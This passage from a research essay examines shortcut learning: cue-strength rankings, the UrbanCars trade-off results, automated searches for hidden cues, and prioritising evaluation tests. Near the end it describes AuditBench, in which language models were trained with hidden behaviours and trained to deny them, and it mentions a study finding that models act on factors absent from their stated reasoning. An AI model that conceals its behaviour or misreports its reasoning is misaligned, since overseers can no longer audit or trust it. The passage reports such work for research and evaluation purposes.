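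If the strengths of individual cues add together, an evaluator can calculate which combinations are dangerous. In Alavi's experiments with four planted shortcuts, the effects of changing one at a time explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several changed together. However, these effects were measured on the trained networks, so the result does not show that a ranking made before training would predict accuracy as well.

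Evidence from other settings is less encouraging. In the feature-strength study, the pairwise ranking did not carry over straightforwardly to six cues at once. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers seemed to rely less on a strong shortcut when the data also contained a weak one, and that the effects of such interactions are still unknown.

### When one fix strengthens another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when developers fix only one of several shortcuts. Its dataset, UrbanCars, consists of pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds, each with another object added. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither matches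 in 0.25%.

They then tried several methods that use labels for a shortcut to reduce the network's reliance on it. One, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives more weight in training to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. The table shows how many percentage points ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from its level on pictures distributed as in training.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
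|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Using labels for only one cue, either the background or the object, made the network rely less on that cue and more on the other. Across four methods, this multiplied the accuracy loss from the unlabeled cue by 1.2 to 3.9. Combinations of cues also need their own tests, because the ordinary network's separate losses add up to 26.5 points, but it lost 69.2 points when both cues conflicted.

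Alavi's rule can explain the trade-off. For example, a car might have strength 3, its background 5 and an object 4. If only the object is unusual, the total is 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, and the network answers correctly because of the background. When developers remove the network's reliance on the background, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer is wrong. If the background and object are both unusual, the same fix raises the total from −6 to −1. The theory therefore predicts that fixing one shortcut never makes the worst case worse, although it can harm other cases. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, in which the loss with both cues unusual fell for all four methods, whichever shortcut had labels.

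Alavi repeated the experiment on bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. To stop the network from relying on a shortcut, Alavi trained it on edited pictures in which that cue varied at random.

| Shortcuts fixed | Accuracy, only background misleading | Accuracy, only watermark misleading | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
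| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Each fix raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered it where the other shortcut was misleading. Fixing some shortcuts did not protect the network against the rest. When Alavi fixed four of eight planted shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

A model that passed the conflict test for one cue can therefore fail it after developers fix another cue. An evaluator should repeat earlier tests after every fix, so each cue on the list takes more work than a single test.

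Checking which cues a network uses early in training is an unreliable substitute for a full list of cues. After one epoch on UrbanCars, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were around 71%. Methods that guessed the shortcut from a network trained for one epoch reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. When the network was trained for two epochs, the same methods did the opposite. Lim and colleagues had a related problem, as their availability score missed a shortcut that the network learned later.

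### The cue that nobody had listed

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton sellers' websites. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images reduced ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and a wide range of models lost 10.7 points on average. Larger models and models trained on billions of images lost less, but every model lost some accuracy.

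No ranking of colour, shape, texture and background would have predicted this, because it would not have included the watermark. Scimeca and colleagues' face networks may also have relied on an unlabelled cue to reach perfect accuracy. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones. It adds that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful cues.

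Supporters of testing fewer cues can fairly reply that a longer list would not have included the watermark either. Testing fewer known cues also gives evaluators more time to search for new ones, though how much this helps depends on how well the search methods work.

### Automated searches and their hit rates

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for factors that change a language model's decisions but do not appear in its stated reasoning. A second language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of many inputs, one with the factor and one without. The researchers keep a factor if it shifts the decisions by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

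The researchers ran the search on seven models that made hiring, loan and admission decisions. It found gender and race effects that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and new factors such as English proficiency and the formality of an application. Most of the effects were 2 to 6 percentage points. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain factors, the search detected 34 of 40 planted cases. It missed the other six because it misclassified the factors as ones the model had mentioned.

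This method's search discards factors that the model cites. Evaluators looking for shortcuts would need to keep those factors, because a model can also rely on a spurious cue that it cites.

*UNMASK* uses a language model to write surface patterns as short programs, so that a computer can check every training example for them. In online comments labelled for toxicity, these patterns recovered six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, while a simpler search for individual words recovered none. *UNMASK* cannot find a cue that is hard to express as a program, such as a passage's style.

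Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. To look for shortcuts, they masked parts of each recording and found the moments that most affected the classifier's answer. Six audio models then described those moments, and the researchers kept descriptions on which at least three models agreed.

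The classifier learned to use four of the five planted sounds as shortcuts, and the search clearly named three of them. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, the search produced only "continuous sound". The classifier did not learn to use the fifth, ticking clocks in recordings of dogs, and the search did not report it. This method does not need recordings in which the cues conflict, so it is useful for confounded data.

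Other methods start from a model's mistakes. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses language models to propose conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and checks whether errors become more common as a picture fits the condition better. It recovered 90% of the failure patterns that experts had defined, and 74% of its proposals were relevant. A method based on combinations of tags recovered 71%, with 36% of its proposals relevant. Not all of these failure patterns are shortcuts, because some involve objects that are hard to see.

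Alavi's version compares pictures that the network gets wrong or is unsure about with those it classifies most confidently, then edits the pictures to test the differences. The table gives the hit rates of all these searches.

| Setting | Known targets | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by a language model | 40 planted biases | 34 |
| Toxicity of comments | 8 annotated identity groups | 6 |
| Sound recordings | 4 learned shortcuts | 3 clearly |
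| Object detection | Failure patterns defined by experts | 90% |
| Image classification | Shortcuts in 5 datasets | 4 by a lenient standard, 2 by a strict one |

The rates are not comparable, because some targets were much easier than others. They are also all for cues that researchers already knew. The chance of finding a cue that nobody has thought of could be much lower, especially since several methods can detect only what a language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Results also vary between runs. With five seeds on the loan task, their search found a gender effect in all five runs and an English proficiency effect in four.

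Automated searches can raise false alarms too. The first version of Alavi's method wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts, such as exchanging one background for another of the same kind. Comparing each edit with a similar harmless one reduced the false alarms to zero. Producing good edits was harder than naming the shortcuts. Only 14% to 43% of an image generator's accepted edits changed the background as intended. Automated searches may therefore give evaluators more cues to test without making the conflict tests much easier to build.

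### Testing later or not at all

A ranking must be much more accurate to justify cancelling tests than to justify reordering them. Suppose that an evaluator ranks 18 of the 36 rivals as stronger than the intended cue and 18 as weaker, and that 7.6% of the predictions in each half are wrong. Testing the first half would find about 16.6 of the 18 rivals that really are stronger, leaving about 1.4 in the second half. The evaluator would miss those if they cancelled the remaining tests instead of postponing them.

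If there isn't time to run every test, testing a random sample of the low-ranked cues is a way to check the ranking. If 18 tests were cancelled and two of them would have revealed shortcuts, a random five of the 18 would include at least one of those two about half the time. Finding a shortcut would be a reason to distrust the ranking and test the remaining cues, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the ranking is right.

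The order of tests should also depend on how much harm each shortcut would cause. Evaluators should test a cue that the network has a 5% chance of adopting before one with a 50% chance if the first would cause 100 times as much harm. The strength scale doesn't measure harm, so evaluators have to judge that themselves.

The best reason to drop a test is that the training data contain many examples in which the cue disagrees with the intended one, as with Spanish in the invented table. Low strength is a weaker reason, because several weak cues can together outweigh the intended one. If developers collect new data, they should put dropped cues back on the list, since the new data might confound them with the intended cue.

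### From classifiers to trained agents

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* treats goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and spurious correlations as different names for one problem. If they are, cue rankings from classifiers should help predict which goals trained agents adopt. Some evidence supports this. In the feature-strength study, cheerful or cautious behaviour usually followed the same cue as the labels did. Cruz and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning also tended to use the more extractable cue.

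These experiments involved short texts. Forecasting is harder for an agent that acts over many steps than for a classifier. The agent's own actions help determine which situations it meets during training, so nobody can count in advance how often two cues will conflict. For example, an agent that always runs to the right may never encounter a coin on the left. People may also describe the cue wrongly, as they did with the maze agents that seemed to prefer colour.

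How developers train a model also affects how easily evaluators can find what it learned. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. They trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An automated investigator was more successful with models trained on synthetic documents than with those trained on demonstrations. Unlike most shortcuts, these behaviours were planted deliberately, but the result suggests that a hit rate measured after one kind of training may not apply to another.

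The feature-strength study lists trained policies and reinforcement learning as open work. The most useful missing experiment would be to measure cue strengths on classifiers and record a forecast for each pair of cues, then train many agents by reinforcement learning on tasks where the same cues are confounded and run conflict tests. Researchers also need to test the whole procedure on realistic training data with many cues. One team could choose a short list of cues to test while another tests every cue, and researchers could then count the harmful shortcuts that the short list missed.
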